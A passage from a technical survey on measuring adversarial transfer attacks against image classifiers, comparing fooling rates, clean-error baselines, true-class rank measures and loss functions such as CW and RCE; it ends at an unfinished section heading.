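Switching from I-FGSM to DI nearly doubles the fooling rate on VGG-16 but raises the rate on AT by only 1.7 points. Similarly, 17 of the benchmark's 27 gradient-based attacks score between 39.7% and 42.1% on AT, but between 36.5% and 74.9% on VGG-16. If the attacks were causing most of AT's errors, their scores on AT should vary much more.

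Wang and colleagues do not give AT's error rate on the clean photographs, so the share of errors caused by the attacks can only be estimated. The lowest score for any untargeted attack on AT is 38.4%, by ADA, which trains a generator to produce its perturbations. AT therefore misclassifies at most 38.4% of the clean images, unless ADA corrected more mistakes than it caused. This ceiling is rough because a perturbation can correct a mistake by accident, as happened with ten images in the worked example.

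There is no equally good floor for the fooling rate. Other adversarially trained networks have similar clean error rates, though on different images. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that an adversarially trained ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 misclassify 38.5% and 37.8% of clean images, respectively. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) lists five robust versions of ResNet-50 with clean error rates from 26.3% to 45.5%, so architecture alone does not determine the clean error rate.

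The exact weights matter because a version of AT trained with another perturbation budget would probably have a different clean error. AT was trained with a fast adversarial training method that Wong, Rice and Kolter published in 2020. *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024) uses a ResNet-50 that they released, trained against perturbations of up to 4/255, a quarter of the benchmark's budget.

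The table below gives the smallest share of AT's initially correct images that the attack could have turned into errors, based on the benchmark's scores and three possible values of AT's clean error. These minimums assume that the attack corrected none of AT's mistakes.

| Attack | If clean error is 38% | If 34% | If 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 2.7% | 8.6% | 13.9% |
| MI | 4.2% | 10.0% | 15.1% |
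| OPS | 36.9% | 40.8% | 44.1% |
| DRA | 52.9% | 55.8% | 58.3% |

I-FGSM added only 1.7 points to AT's 39.7% fooling rate if the clean error was 38%, and 9.7 points, about a quarter of the total, if it was 30%. If the attack also corrected one in twenty of AT's mistakes, the 2.7% in the first column would become 5.8%. A clean error in the high thirties is most likely, because the scores cluster tightly just above 38.4%. It could be lower, since even a weak perturbation of 16/255 probably causes some errors. In either case, most of the 40% comes from AT's error rate on clean images. Running AT on the 1,000 clean photographs would take minutes and show the actual clean error. Every table of transfer results ought to start with a row for the clean images.

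Randomised smoothing (RS) shows the same pattern at a lower level, with no attack scoring below 26.2%. On HGD, by contrast, ADA scores only 1.4%. HGD's clean error is therefore probably tiny, and nearly all of the 98.1% for OPS comes from the attack itself.

Two attacks on the same victim can still be compared despite these clean errors. Both start from the same errors, so the difference between their scores comes from the attacks. For example, MI and TI both fool VGG-16 57.9% of the time, but on DiffPure TI scores 32.3% and MI only 13.3%. Tests on VGG-16 alone would not have revealed this 19-point difference between the attacks.

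Comparisons between victims are less reliable. Under I-FGSM, AT's error rate is nearly seven times HGD's, but under OPS and DRA, AT has the lowest error rate of the five defended victims and HGD has the highest. AT is more robust than HGD, although it makes so many errors even without an attack that its advantage appears only when the attack is strong.

Averages over victims also include the clean errors. Those of AT and RS together add about 5 points to every attack's average over the 13 networks and defences, which is nearly a fifth of I-FGSM's 27.7% average.

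### Choosing which examples to count

The error rate over all examples is the right measure for an operator who wants to know how often a classifier will be wrong under attack, because a wrong label does the same damage whether or not the attack caused it. By this measure, HGD is better than AT against I-FGSM, and AT is better against OPS. To find out how much error the attack added, the operator also needs the victim's clean error, or else the error rate over only the images that the victim classified correctly before the attack. This second rate is also better for comparing victims of different accuracy, although each victim is then tested on its own set of images, and a weak victim's set contains only the easier ones.

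An attacker can test each example on the source before sending it and discard the failures. The survey's rate measures how often the remaining examples fool the victim. This can make a poor attack look effective. An attack that fools the source on ten images out of 1,000, and the victim on nine of those ten, has a rate of 90% but gives the attacker only nine usable images.

An attacker may also have several source models. Mamede and colleagues used two attacks, with a budget of 8/255, to make adversarial versions of 2,000 fake images on each of their 60 detectors. Averaged over single sources, the success rate was 7.21% for one attack and 19.52% for the other. They then counted a fake as a success if either attack on any source produced a version that fooled the victim. This raised the rate to 64.48%, even though they excluded sources that had the victim's architecture or had trained on all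 of the victim's fakes.

Both calculations use the same adversarial images. The first counts individual attempts, and the second counts fakes for which at least one attempt worked. The second, higher figure is an upper limit for this pool of sources, since an attacker would need feedback from the victim to know which version to send. But the average is a poor measure of the risk if the attacker can keep trying.

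For a researcher who wants to know whether two models share the same weaknesses, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny argues for the strictest rate. The alternative is a joint probability, the share of all images on which both models were right and the attack then fooled both. In the worked example that is 245 out of 1,000, or 24.5%, which is also the product of two quantities:

$$\frac{245}{1000} = \frac{740}{1000} \times \frac{245}{740}$$

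The first factor depends on the accuracy of the two models and on how well the attack works on the source model. Only the second factor describes how examples transfer from the source to the other model. A change in the joint probability could come from either factor.

The distinction matters in the thesis, where Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny trained models to be smoother, limiting how far a small change in the input can move the output. Each smoother model was harder to fool, but adversarial examples transferred between such models more often. Suppose that smoothing cuts the number of images in the strictest denominator from 740 to 400, and that 200 of those now fool the victim. The joint probability falls from 24.5% to 20%, while the conditional rate rises from 33.1% to 50%. A researcher who looked only at the joint probability would conclude that transfer had declined.

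The attack still affects the conditional rate somewhat. A robust source may be fooled only on fragile images, whose adversarial versions would easily fool the victim too. Part of a rise from 33.1% to 50% could then come from an easier set of images. Comparing the two pairs of models only on images where the attack fooled both sources would remove this difference but leave a smaller sample.

The joint probability is still the right quantity for some purposes. If a system raises an alarm whenever two models disagree, its operator cares about how often one image fools both. A high conditional rate matters little to the operator if the attack almost never fools the first model.

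### Targeted versions

For a targeted attack, the victim must give the target class $t$, so the simplest version is

$$T_{all} = \frac{\#\{v(x_{adv}) = t\}}{N}$$

Errors on clean images hardly affect the targeted fooling rate, because a victim model that misclassifies a clean photograph seldom predicts the attacker's target class. In the benchmark's targeted tests, every attack except OPS scores 0.3% or less on AT, while untargeted scores on the same network are all at least 38.4%.

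*Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020) measured targeted success only on images that both networks classified correctly before the attack. It also measured error on these images, the share of targeted examples that the victim gave any wrong label. The attack trains small classifiers on the source's internal features, then alters the image until its features resemble those of the target class. One variant also pushes the features away from the true class, and another pushes them in any direction away from where they started.

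With DenseNet-121 as the source and VGG-19 as the victim, the first variant had a higher error rate than the second (91.9% vs. 81.2%) but a lower targeted success rate (21.7% vs. 29.0%). Which variant is better depends on whether the attacker would accept any wrong label, so a paper on targeted attacks should report both rates.

In an appendix, Inkawhich and colleagues add two rates that count only examples that worked on the source. The untargeted transfer rate is the share of examples fooling the source that also fool the victim, the same quantity as $R_{source}$. The targeted transfer rate is

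$$T_{source} = \frac{\#\{s(x_{adv}) = t,\; v(x_{adv}) = t\}}{\#\{s(x_{adv}) = t\}}$$

Gu and colleagues also require that the source first got the clean image right, a condition that is missing from their untargeted formula. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny again requires it of both models:

$$T_{both} = \frac{\#\{s(x) = v(x) = y,\; s(x_{adv}) = t,\; v(x_{adv}) = t\}}{\#\{s(x) = v(x) = y,\; s(x_{adv}) = t\}}$$

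The source's own success rate matters more in targeted tests than in untargeted ones, because some targeted attacks often miss the target class even on the source. The benchmark's Logit attack, which directly raises the target class's logit, reaches the target for 57.2% of the images on ResNet-50, the source, and for 22.8% on VGG-16. The targeted transfer rate is therefore at most 22.8 / 57.2, or 39.9%, which it reaches only if every success on VGG-16 is also a success on ResNet-50. The published 22.8% reflects both the attack's failures on the source and the loss in transfer.

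### Why researchers still count first places

All these rates use only the top class in the victim model's ranking. Researchers still use them partly because many systems act on a single label. For example, a filter for fake pictures either blocks a picture or lets it through, and the second-ranked class doesn't affect that decision, however close it was to first.

A second reason is that researchers can often get only a label. A service may return its top label without any scores, and the error rate over all examples then takes one query per image, while rates that depend on the victim's label for the clean image take two. Top-one counts can also be compared with more than a decade of earlier results, provided that the researchers counted the same examples.

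Researchers could remove that last uncertainty by publishing five labels for each image: the true class, and the labels that the source and victim models each gave before and after the attack. A targeted attack would need a sixth label, the target class. Readers could then compute every rate in this section, including those the researchers did not choose.

The top-one fooling rate is a poor match for systems that show users several suggestions or act only when a score is high enough. If a photo service offers five tags, an attack that moves the true class from first to second place does little harm but counts as a full success. The fooling rate at $k$, which requires the true class to drop out of the first $k$ places, suits a service like this better, but computing it requires more of the victim model's output than its top label.

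## Computing the rank of the true or target class

The interest class rank (ICR), from *Investigating Top-$k$ White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, is the simplest measure that captures more than the victim model's top label. It is the rank of one class after the attack, with classes ordered from highest score to lowest. That class is the true class for an untargeted attack and the target class for a targeted attack.

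Rank 1 is the highest place. On ImageNet, a perfect untargeted attack moves the true class to rank 1,000, and a perfect targeted attack moves the target class to rank 1. A mean ICR of 300 is therefore a large effect for an untargeted attack but a poor result for a targeted one.

In the invented example of the tabby cat, the true class has an ICR of 2 for copy A and 5 for copy B. If the target class is "toaster", its ICR is 5 for copy A and 4 for copy B.

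### From scores to a rank

The computation takes five steps:

1. Give the victim model the clean image and record its logit for every class.
2. Give it the saved adversarial example and record the logits again.
3. Pick the class to follow, which is the true class or the target class.
4. In each set of logits, count the classes that score higher than this one and add 1.
5. Store both ranks for every image before averaging anything.

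For copy B, four classes score higher than the cat's 0.5, so its rank is 5.

Step 4 needs a rule for ties. Most work on this problem comes from link prediction, where a model ranks possible answers to fill a gap in a database of facts. Berrendorf, Faerman and colleagues (2020), in *On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation of Entity Alignment or Link Prediction*, reviewed the code behind many papers and found several competing rules, which the papers usually didn't state. The "optimistic" rank puts the class first among those with the same score, and the "pessimistic" rank puts it last. The "realistic" rank is the average of the two. Many programs sort the scores and use whatever position the class ends up in.

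Common software libraries also handle ties differently. The documentation for TensorFlow's *tf.math.in_top_k* has an example with four classes, numbered 0 to 3, whose scores are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0. The function reports that class 1 is in the top two, because when a tie crosses the top-two boundary it includes every tied class. scikit-learn's *top_k_accuracy_score* picks the highest-numbered class first among ties, so it would put class 3 in second place and leave class 1 out. PyTorch's *torch.argsort* does not guarantee the order of equal scores unless the user asks for a stable sort.

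The extreme case is a network that gives all 1,000 classes the same score. Its optimistic rank is 1 for every image, so an untargeted attack would appear to have failed completely and a targeted attack to have succeeded completely. The pessimistic rank is 1,000, which reverses both conclusions. *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (2020) gives the same warning about link prediction, where a model that scores everything equally gets perfect results under the most permissive rule. Berrendorf and colleagues recommend the realistic rank, which would be 500.5 here. For a class $c$ with logit $z_c$, it is

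$$r = 1 + \#\{j \neq c : z_j > z_c\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\#\{j \neq c : z_j = z_c\}$$

Exact ties between logits are rare in 32-bit precision but common at lower precision. *Investigating Top-$k$ White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* reports that ResNet-50's logits for a clean photograph have a mean of about zero and a standard deviation of about 2.45. If they roughly follow a bell curve, around 130 of the 1,000 classes have logits between 1 and 2. The 16-bit format bfloat16, often used to save memory, has only 128 different values in that range, so many of these classes end up with the same logit as another class. These ties usually shift a rank by only a place or two.

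Rounded probabilities cause much larger errors. Suppose a service rounds to four decimal places and 900 of 1,000 classes come out as 0.0000. If the true class is one of them, its rank could be anything from 101 to 1,000. Researchers should therefore compute ranks from unrounded logits whenever they have them, and state their rule for ties.

### The fooling rate at k

If $r_i$ is the true class's rank for image $i$ after the attack and $N$ is the number of images, the share of adversarial examples that push the true class out of the first $k$ places is

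$$F(k) = \frac{\#\{i : r_i > k\}}{N}$$

$F(1)$ is the ordinary top-one fooling rate. As $k$ grows, the test gets stricter, so the rate can only fall or stay level. For the two cat images, $F(1)$ is 100%, and $F(2)$, $F(3)$ and $F(4)$ are all 50%. $F(5)$ must be zero because there are only five classes. For the same reason, the largest useful $k$ with 1,000 classes is 999.

Mopuri and colleagues named this measure in 2020, but Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu had already plotted the fooling rate at different ranks in *FDA* (2019). Mopuri and colleagues track the rank of the label that the network predicted before the attack, which in their test was always the true class.

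The targeted version is the share of examples that bring the target class into the first $k$ places:

$$S(k) = \frac{\#\{i : r_i \leq k\}}{N}$$

where $r_i$ is now the target class's rank. This test gets easier as $k$ grows.

The papers do not agree on how to count a rank of exactly $k$. In one passage, *Investigating Top-$k$ White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* counts an untargeted attack as successful if the true class's rank is "larger than or equal to $k$", but its worked example requires the rank to be larger than $k$. Under the first rule, every attack would have a success rate of 100% at $k = 1$, even one that changes nothing, because no rank is smaller than 1. The second rule must be the intended one, and the formula for $F(k)$ uses it. The same passage requires a targeted attack to bring the target's rank below $k$, which would make success at $k = 1$ impossible.

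Mopuri and colleagues make a similar slip. Their formula requires a rank larger than $k$, which means that at least $k$ other labels score higher, but their text says at least $k - 1$. These differences shift the whole curve by one place. The shift hardly matters at $k = 100$, but at $k = 2$ it determines whether a true class ranked second counts as a success.

*On Success and Simplicity* (2026) applies the measure to models that match pictures with captions. It counts an attack as successful at $k$ if an originally correct match is no longer among the first $k$ search results.

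Mopuri and colleagues summarized the curve as a single number, the area under it, computed from seven values of $k$: 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The area is near 1 if the attack pushes the original label out of the first 100 places on nearly every image. It is near 0 for DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, because DeepFool never pushed the original label below third place in 10,000 images. Because the curve stops at 100, a true class in 101st place counts the same as one in last place. Five of the seven values are 20 or lower, so the second half of the range depends on only two measurements, at 50 and 100. Two areas are comparable only if they are based on the same values of $k$.

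### Old label new rank and new label old rank

Ganeshan and colleagues proposed two measures, each meant to show a weakness in attacks that the fooling rate hides. Some attacks change the label only to a very similar class. Others produce a very different label but leave the original one with a fairly high score.

The old label new rank (OLNR) is the rank, after the attack, of the label the network originally predicted. The new label old rank (NLOR) is the rank, before the attack, of the label the network predicts afterward. A large OLNR means that the original label has dropped far down the ranking, and a large NLOR means that the new label was unlikely for the clean image.

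In the cat example, the new label, "lynx", ranked second for the clean photograph, so the NLOR is 2 for both copies. The OLNR is 2 for copy A and 5 for copy B. NLOR is the only one of these measures that depends on which wrong label the network chose, and computing it requires the scores for the clean image.

OLNR looks very similar to the ICR of an untargeted attack. One difference is that OLNR tracks the rank of the predicted label, whereas ICR tracks the rank of the true class. Suppose a network labels a clean photograph of a cat "lynx", and the attack pushes "lynx" down to 30th place and "cat" down to 3rd. The OLNR is then 30 and the ICR is 3.

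This difference appears in *Investigating Top-$k$ White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, where one attack had a mean ICR of 1,000.00 on its own source model but a mean OLNR of only 979.63. The paper attributes the gap to images that the network had misclassified before the attack. Wherever the old label was the true class, it must have ended in last place, so the shortfall of about 20 comes entirely from the other images. In each of those, the old label can be at most 999 places above last, so at least 2% of the images had been misclassified.

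The second difference is that Ganeshan and colleagues average OLNR and NLOR over misclassified images only, while mean ICR covers every image. If all the images were correctly classified before the attack, then

$$\text{mean ICR} = (1 - F(1)) \times 1 + F(1) \times \text{OLNR}$$

because the true class is still first wherever the attack failed. An attack that fools the victim on one image in 1,000 and sends that image's label to 900th place has an OLNR of 900. Its mean ICR is 1.9. OLNR therefore needs the fooling rate next to it, as in the tables of Ganeshan and colleagues.

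"Misclassified" is also slightly ambiguous. It could mean that the label after the attack is wrong, or that the attack changed the label, as in Ganeshan and colleagues' definition of the fooling rate. If the network gives a photograph the same wrong label before and after the attack, the photograph counts as misclassified only in the first sense, with an OLNR of 1. Using only images that the victim classified correctly before the attack removes this ambiguity and makes OLNR the rank of the true class.

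### How the mean rank and the fooling rates are linked

The mean ICR of an untargeted attack is fully determined by the fooling rates at all values of $k$. A true class in 5th place has dropped out of the first 1, the first 2, the first 3 and the first 4 places, so the attack succeeds at four values of $k$. In general, an attack that leaves the true class at rank $r$ succeeds at exactly $r - 1$ values of $k$. The rank is therefore 1 plus the number of successes, and averaging over all images gives

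$$\text{mean ICR} = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} F(k)$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. For the two cat images, this is 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 3.5, the mean of 2 and 5.

For a targeted attack, the share of images on which the target class is still outside the first $k$ places is $1 - S(k)$. Putting this in place of $F(k)$ gives

$$\text{mean ICR} = K - \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} S(k)$$

With "toaster" as the target, $S(1)$, $S(2)$ and $S(3)$ are zero and $S(4)$ is 50%. The mean rank is 5 − 0.5 = 4.5, which matches the average of the two ranks, 5 and 4.

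Both formulas assume whole-number ranks. A class that ties for 2nd and 3rd place has a realistic rank of 2.5, but the formula for $F(k)$ counts a success at both $k = 1$ and $k = 2$, which would make the rank 3. Counting only half a success at $k = 2$, because only one of the two possible orders is a success there, gives the realistic rank of 2.5.

On ImageNet the sum has 999 terms, and the top-one fooling rate is one of them. Raising that rate by 10 percentage points just by moving true classes from first place to second raises the mean ICR by 0.1. Sending the true class from first place to last on one image in 100 raises the mean by about 10. One attack can therefore easily be stronger than another by mean rank but weaker by top-one rate.

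### Ten images, two attacks

For one image, ICR shows at which values of $k$ an attack succeeded. If the true class ranks 20th, the attack succeeded at every $k$ up to 19 and failed from 20 on. The full list of ranks in a test likewise gives the success rate at every $k$. *Investigating Top-$k$ White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* presents ICR as a single value that gives an attack's success at every $k$, but its tables report the mean ICR, which does not determine those rates.

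Suppose two untargeted attacks each alter the same ten images, all of which the victim model originally classified correctly. Attack A moves the true class to 2nd place on eight images and leaves it in 1st on two. Attack B leaves it in 1st place on six images and moves it to 400th, 500th, 600th and 700th on the other four.

| Measure | Attack A | Attack B | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-one fooling rate | 80% | 40% | A |
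| Fooling rate at 5 | 0% | 40% | B |
| Median rank | 2 | 1 | A |
| Mean rank (mean ICR) | 1.8 | 220.6 | B |
| Mean rank where the label changed (OLNR) | 2 | 550 | B |
| Geometric mean rank | 1.7 | 12.4 | B |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.600 | 0.601 | Almost equal |

Attack A changes the victim model's top label twice as often as attack B, but the true class stays in the top two. B fails on most images, but when it succeeds, it pushes the true class much further down the ranking. A filter that acts on the top label is therefore more vulnerable to A, while a service that shows five tags is vulnerable only to B.

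B's mean of 220.6 describes its results poorly, because none of the ten images has a rank near 220. Suppose a third attack, C, leaves the true class in 221st place six times and in 220th place four times. Its mean is also 220.6, but it fools the victim on all ten images, while B fools it on four. C's fooling rate is still 100% at $k = 219$. At $k = 300$, B has the higher rate, at 40% compared with zero for C.

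The mean does limit the curve. In a large test with 1,000 classes, each fooled image can add at most 999 places, so a mean ICR of 220.6 implies a top-one fooling rate of at least 22%, though the rate could be anywhere from there to 100%. A mean close to 1 is more informative. Every image whose true class falls out of the first ten places adds at least 10 places to the total, so A's mean of 1.8 means its fooling rate at 10 is at most 8%.

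The median has the opposite weakness. B's median is 1, the same as for an attack that did nothing, and it would stay at 1 even if the four fooled images all had ranks of 1,000. The median is 1 for any untargeted attack that fools fewer than half the images, so it cannot distinguish between such attacks. When an attack fools more than half, the median is useful because a few extreme ranks cannot distort it.

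The curve of $F(k)$ for A starts at 80% and is zero from $k = 2$ on. B's stays at 40% up to $k = 399$, then falls by 10 points at each of 400, 500, 600 and 700. The average height of the curve over all 999 values of $k$ is 0.0008 for A and 0.22 for B, which is about 275 times as high. Cutting the curve off at $k = 100$, as Mopuri and colleagues do, changes the averages to 0.008 and 0.40, so B's is only 50 times A's. The cut-off also gives B the same average as an attack that leaves all four fooled images in 101st place.

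The mean reciprocal rank is the average of $1/r$, so for an untargeted attack a lower value means a stronger attack. Dropping from 1st to 2nd place lowers $1/r$ by 0.5, and dropping from 2nd to 1,000th lowers it by another 0.499. Eight small drops therefore count almost exactly as much as four huge ones. The mean reciprocal rank is a weighted sum of the same fooling rates:

$$\text{mean reciprocal rank} = 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{F(k)}{k(k+1)}$$

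The top-one fooling rate has weight 1/2, the rate at 2 has weight 1/6, and the rate at 3 has weight 1/12. The rates from $k = 100$ on have a combined weight of less than 1%, whereas they make up 900 of the 999 terms in the ordinary mean.

Link-prediction researchers have argued about these two averages for years. *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* reports that many were switching from the mean rank to the mean reciprocal rank because outliers strongly affect the mean rank. Berrendorf and colleagues advised against relying on the mean reciprocal rank, citing work that found serious flaws in it. Two years later, Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues (2022) noted in *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction* that those criticisms were disputed, and suggested the geometric mean as a compromise. The geometric mean ranks B above A, but by a factor of 7 instead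 of more than 100.

Outliers can matter in a study of transfer attacks, since an image whose true class falls to 700th place shows that the victim's output retains almost no sign of the object. None of the averages suits every purpose, and all of them hide how the ranks are spread. Hoyt and colleagues point out that the distribution of raw ranks gives the full picture. For a test of 1,000 images, that is a list of 1,000 whole numbers, which researchers could easily publish with their results. In a paper with limited space, the top-one rate, the rates at two or three larger values of $k$, and the median and mean ICR would distinguish A, B and C.

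### Chance level and the rank on the clean image

If a class is equally likely to have any of the $K$ ranks, its expected rank is $(K + 1)/2$, which is 500.5 for 1,000 classes. At this chance level, the top-one fooling rate is 99.9%, the targeted success rate is 0.1% and the mean reciprocal rank is about 0.0075. $F(k)$ falls linearly from 99.9% at $k = 1$ to 0.1% at $k = 999$.

If the victim classifies the clean image correctly and the attacker picks one of the other 999 classes at random, the target class starts at an average rank of 501. The baseline is therefore 501 rather than 1,000, and a mean ICR of 480 after the attack means that the attack has moved the target class very little.

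Untargeted attacks start with the true class at or near rank 1 and can push it past the chance level of 500.5. If the true class regularly ranks worse than 500.5, the victim places it lower than a class drawn at random, so the victim's scores still contain information about the true class. If the true class were always last, for example, anyone who knew this could recover the correct label by picking the lowest-ranked class.

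A mean rank of 500.5 can occur even if the ordering has not become random. For example, the mean is 500.5 if the true class is in 1st place for five images and in 1,000th place for five others. The difference would be visible in the curve, which would stay flat at 50% for these ten images instead of falling steadily, as it would for a random ordering.

The chance level also depends on the number of classes. A mean rank of 5.5 is exactly what chance would produce with ten classes, but with 1,000 classes it means that the true class is usually still near the top. Berrendorf and colleagues correct for this with an adjusted index, which in the notation used for ICR is

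$$1 - \frac{\text{mean rank} - 1}{(K - 1)/2}$$

The adjusted value equals 1 if the class is always first, 0 at chance level and −1 if the class is always last. For the ten images, it is 0.998 for attack A and 0.56 for attack B. The adjustment puts two datasets on the same scale, but it does not make them equally hard to attack.

Chance gives a general reference point, but each test also needs its own baseline, the rank of the same class on the clean image. Suppose the victim ranks the true class first on 990 of 1,000 clean photographs and 300th on the other ten, perhaps because ImageNet mislabels them. The mean clean rank is then 3.99. An attack with a mean ICR of 4.5 has therefore added only about half a place, but a reader who assumed a starting rank of 1 would overestimate the increase as 3.5.

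The baseline matters even more for targeted attacks, because the target class can start at any rank. Moving it to 10th place is a small change if it started in 12th and a very large one if it started in 900th. Gao and colleagues found that MI's targeted success rate depended heavily on the target class's starting rank, and its final rank probably does too. The starting rank has to be measured on the victim model, since the source model may rank the classes differently.

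Researchers can report the mean rank before and after the attack, and the difference between the two means is the average change in rank per image. The difference between two medians, however, is generally not the median change. Researchers have to calculate that from the individual images, so the computation stores both ranks for each one.

An alternative is to keep only the images that the victim classified correctly before the attack, as *On Success and Simplicity* does with its matches. The true class then starts at rank 1 on every image, but victims of different accuracy are tested on different images, as with the top-one rates. A paper that reports both ICR and a fooling rate should use the same images for both. Gu and colleagues define the fooling rate only over adversarial examples that fooled the source model but describe ICR without that condition. A paper that followed both definitions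 literally would compute the two measures on different sets of images, and the link between the mean rank and the fooling rates would no longer hold.

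## Reading untargeted results: attacks that tie on fooling rate and differ on rank

An attack can change a classifier's top label and leave the rest of its ranking almost unchanged. DeepFool is the clearest example. When Mopuri and colleagues ran it and six other attacks on four ImageNet networks, without transfer, DeepFool had a very high top-one fooling rate. But on all four networks it almost always just swapped the top two classes, and it never pushed the original label below third place.

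DeepFool treats the boundaries between classes as flat, estimates which one is nearest, and moves the image just across it. The class on the other side is usually the one that ranked second on the clean image. DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, so nothing pushes the original label below second place.

The table gives the area under the fooling-rate curve up to $k = 100$ for DeepFool and two attacks with a budget of 10/255.

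| Attack | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| FGSM | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| PGD | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

PGD can use its full perturbation budget on every image, while DeepFool changes each image as little as it can. DeepFool's score of 0.02 therefore doesn't show how far it could push a label if it kept perturbing the image. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which also tries to keep the perturbation small, scored 0.02 as well. Mopuri and colleagues warn that it does better with a higher learning rate, but with more visible distortion.

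FGSM's 0.19 on ResNet-152 is harder to interpret. The area cannot exceed the top-one fooling rate, so a low value could mean that FGSM rarely changed the label, or that it changed the label without pushing the original one far down the ranking. DeepFool's result is clear only because its top-one rate is known to be high.

### The same gap on victim models

*Investigating Top-$k$ White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* extends this comparison to transfer. It compared cross-entropy, the CW loss (named after Carlini and Wagner) and relative cross-entropy (RCE), which the paper introduced. Each loss was tested in two attacks, plain I-FGSM and MI-DI-TI, which adds momentum, input diversity and the blurred gradient of TI. The experiments used 1,000 photographs, a budget of 16/255 and 20 steps of 4/255.

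All six combinations fooled the source model, ResNet-50, on every image. The table gives the mean rank of the true class (the mean ICR) on the source, then the fooling rate and mean rank on two victim models.

| Attack | Loss | ResNet-50 (source) | DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | CW | 390 | 76.5%, rank 15 | 34.6%, rank 5 |
| I-FGSM | Cross-entropy | 753 | 75.4%, rank 34 | 34.8%, rank 8 |
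| I-FGSM | RCE | 1,000 | 75.8%, rank 72 | 36.8%, rank 13 |
| MI-DI-TI | CW | 427 | 98.1%, rank 78 | 76.8%, rank 39 |
| MI-DI-TI | Cross-entropy | 807 | 99.3%, rank 221 | 82.4%, rank 90 |
| MI-DI-TI | RCE | 1,000 | 99.2%, rank 483 | 83.0%, rank 142 |

With MI-DI-TI, the fooling rates of the three losses on DenseNet-121 differ by at most 12 images in 1,000, but the mean rank of the true class is six times as high with RCE as with CW. Cross-entropy fools one more image than RCE, but its mean rank is less than half as high. With I-FGSM, CW has both the highest fooling rate on DenseNet-121 and the lowest mean rank.

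A few extreme images can raise a mean rank, but they cannot explain all of the difference between 78 and 483. Whatever the individual ranks were, a mean of 78 means that at most 25.6% of the true classes ranked outside the top 300, and a mean of 483 means that at least 26.1% did. RCE must therefore have the higher fooling rate at $k = 300$. The paper's curves show it ahead over a much wider range of $k$, with the largest lead at high values.

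The mean ranks on Inception-v3 are low because I-FGSM fools this model less often than DenseNet-121 and pushes the true class down less when it succeeds. Most I-FGSM examples fail on Inception-v3, and each failure adds a rank of 1 to the mean. Without the failures, the true class falls to an average of 14th place with CW, 20th with cross-entropy and 35th with RCE, compared with 19th, 45th and 95th on DenseNet-121.

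### How each loss changes the logits

The CW loss is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the true class's logit. An attack that raises this loss lowers the true class's logit and raises the highest wrong-class logit.

RCE takes the ordinary cross-entropy for the true class and subtracts the average cross-entropy over all $K$ classes:

$$L_{RCE} = CE(y) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} CE(k)$$

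The cross-entropy for class $k$ is $-z_k + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The logarithm is the same for every class, so it cancels:

$$L_{RCE} = \bar{z} - z_y$$

where $\bar{z}$ is the average logit and $z_y$ the true class's logit. Raising RCE therefore means lowering the true class relative to the average class. The 2022 researchers also noticed that a network's logits almost always add up to about zero. On clean photographs, ResNet-50's logits had an average sum of 0.01, while their absolute values added up to about 1,830. Since the average logit hardly moves from zero, RCE is in practice just the true class's logit with the sign reversed.

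The table illustrates the losses with three classes. The true class, A, has a logit of 1, B has 0.2 and C has −1.2, which gives probabilities of 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07. $P$ is the list of probabilities, and $Y_c$ is a list with 1 for class $c$ and 0 elsewhere. The last three columns show how each loss changes as each logit rises.

| Loss | Gradient on the logits | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW | $Y_B - Y_A$ | −1 | 1 | 0 |
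| Cross-entropy | $P - Y_A$ | −0.36 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| RCE | $1/K - Y_A$ | −0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

How the change divides between the classes matters here, but the overall size of the gradient doesn't, because these attacks use only the sign of the resulting pixel gradient. Suppose an attacker could move the logits directly along these gradients. With CW, A would fall behind B after its logit dropped by 0.4, and behind C after it dropped by 2.2. With RCE, those drops would be 0.53 and 1.47. The true class, A, therefore loses first place sooner with CW but reaches last place sooner with RCE.

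Cross-entropy starts between the two. As B's probability approaches 1, the cross-entropy gradient approaches the CW gradient, so the later steps mostly widen the gap between A and B and do little to lift C above A.

An attacker can change only pixels, so the example shows only the direction of each attack. It also exaggerates how much RCE raises the other classes. With 1,000 classes, RCE pushes each wrong class up only about a thousandth as hard as it pushes the true class down. The larger difference is probably that CW uses part of the perturbation to strengthen one wrong class, while RCE uses nearly all of it against the true class.

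A separate test supports this explanation. Dividing the logits by a temperature before the softmax makes the probabilities more even when the temperature is high and more extreme when it is low. Cross-entropy becomes equivalent to RCE at very high temperatures and to CW at very low ones. On the source model, the true class's mean rank rose from 347 at a temperature of 1/8 to 753 at the usual 1, 947 at 2 and 999.6 at 8, so attacks that concentrated less on nearby classes did push the true class further down. The low-temperature results are less clear, because CW's mean rank is 56 in the same table but about 390 in the paper's other tables, and the paper does not explain the difference.

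In the first few steps of an attack, RCE fools both ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 less often than cross-entropy does, because it doesn't take into account which boundary is nearest. A test with very few steps could therefore make RCE look like the worse loss.

### Does a stronger attack transfer better?

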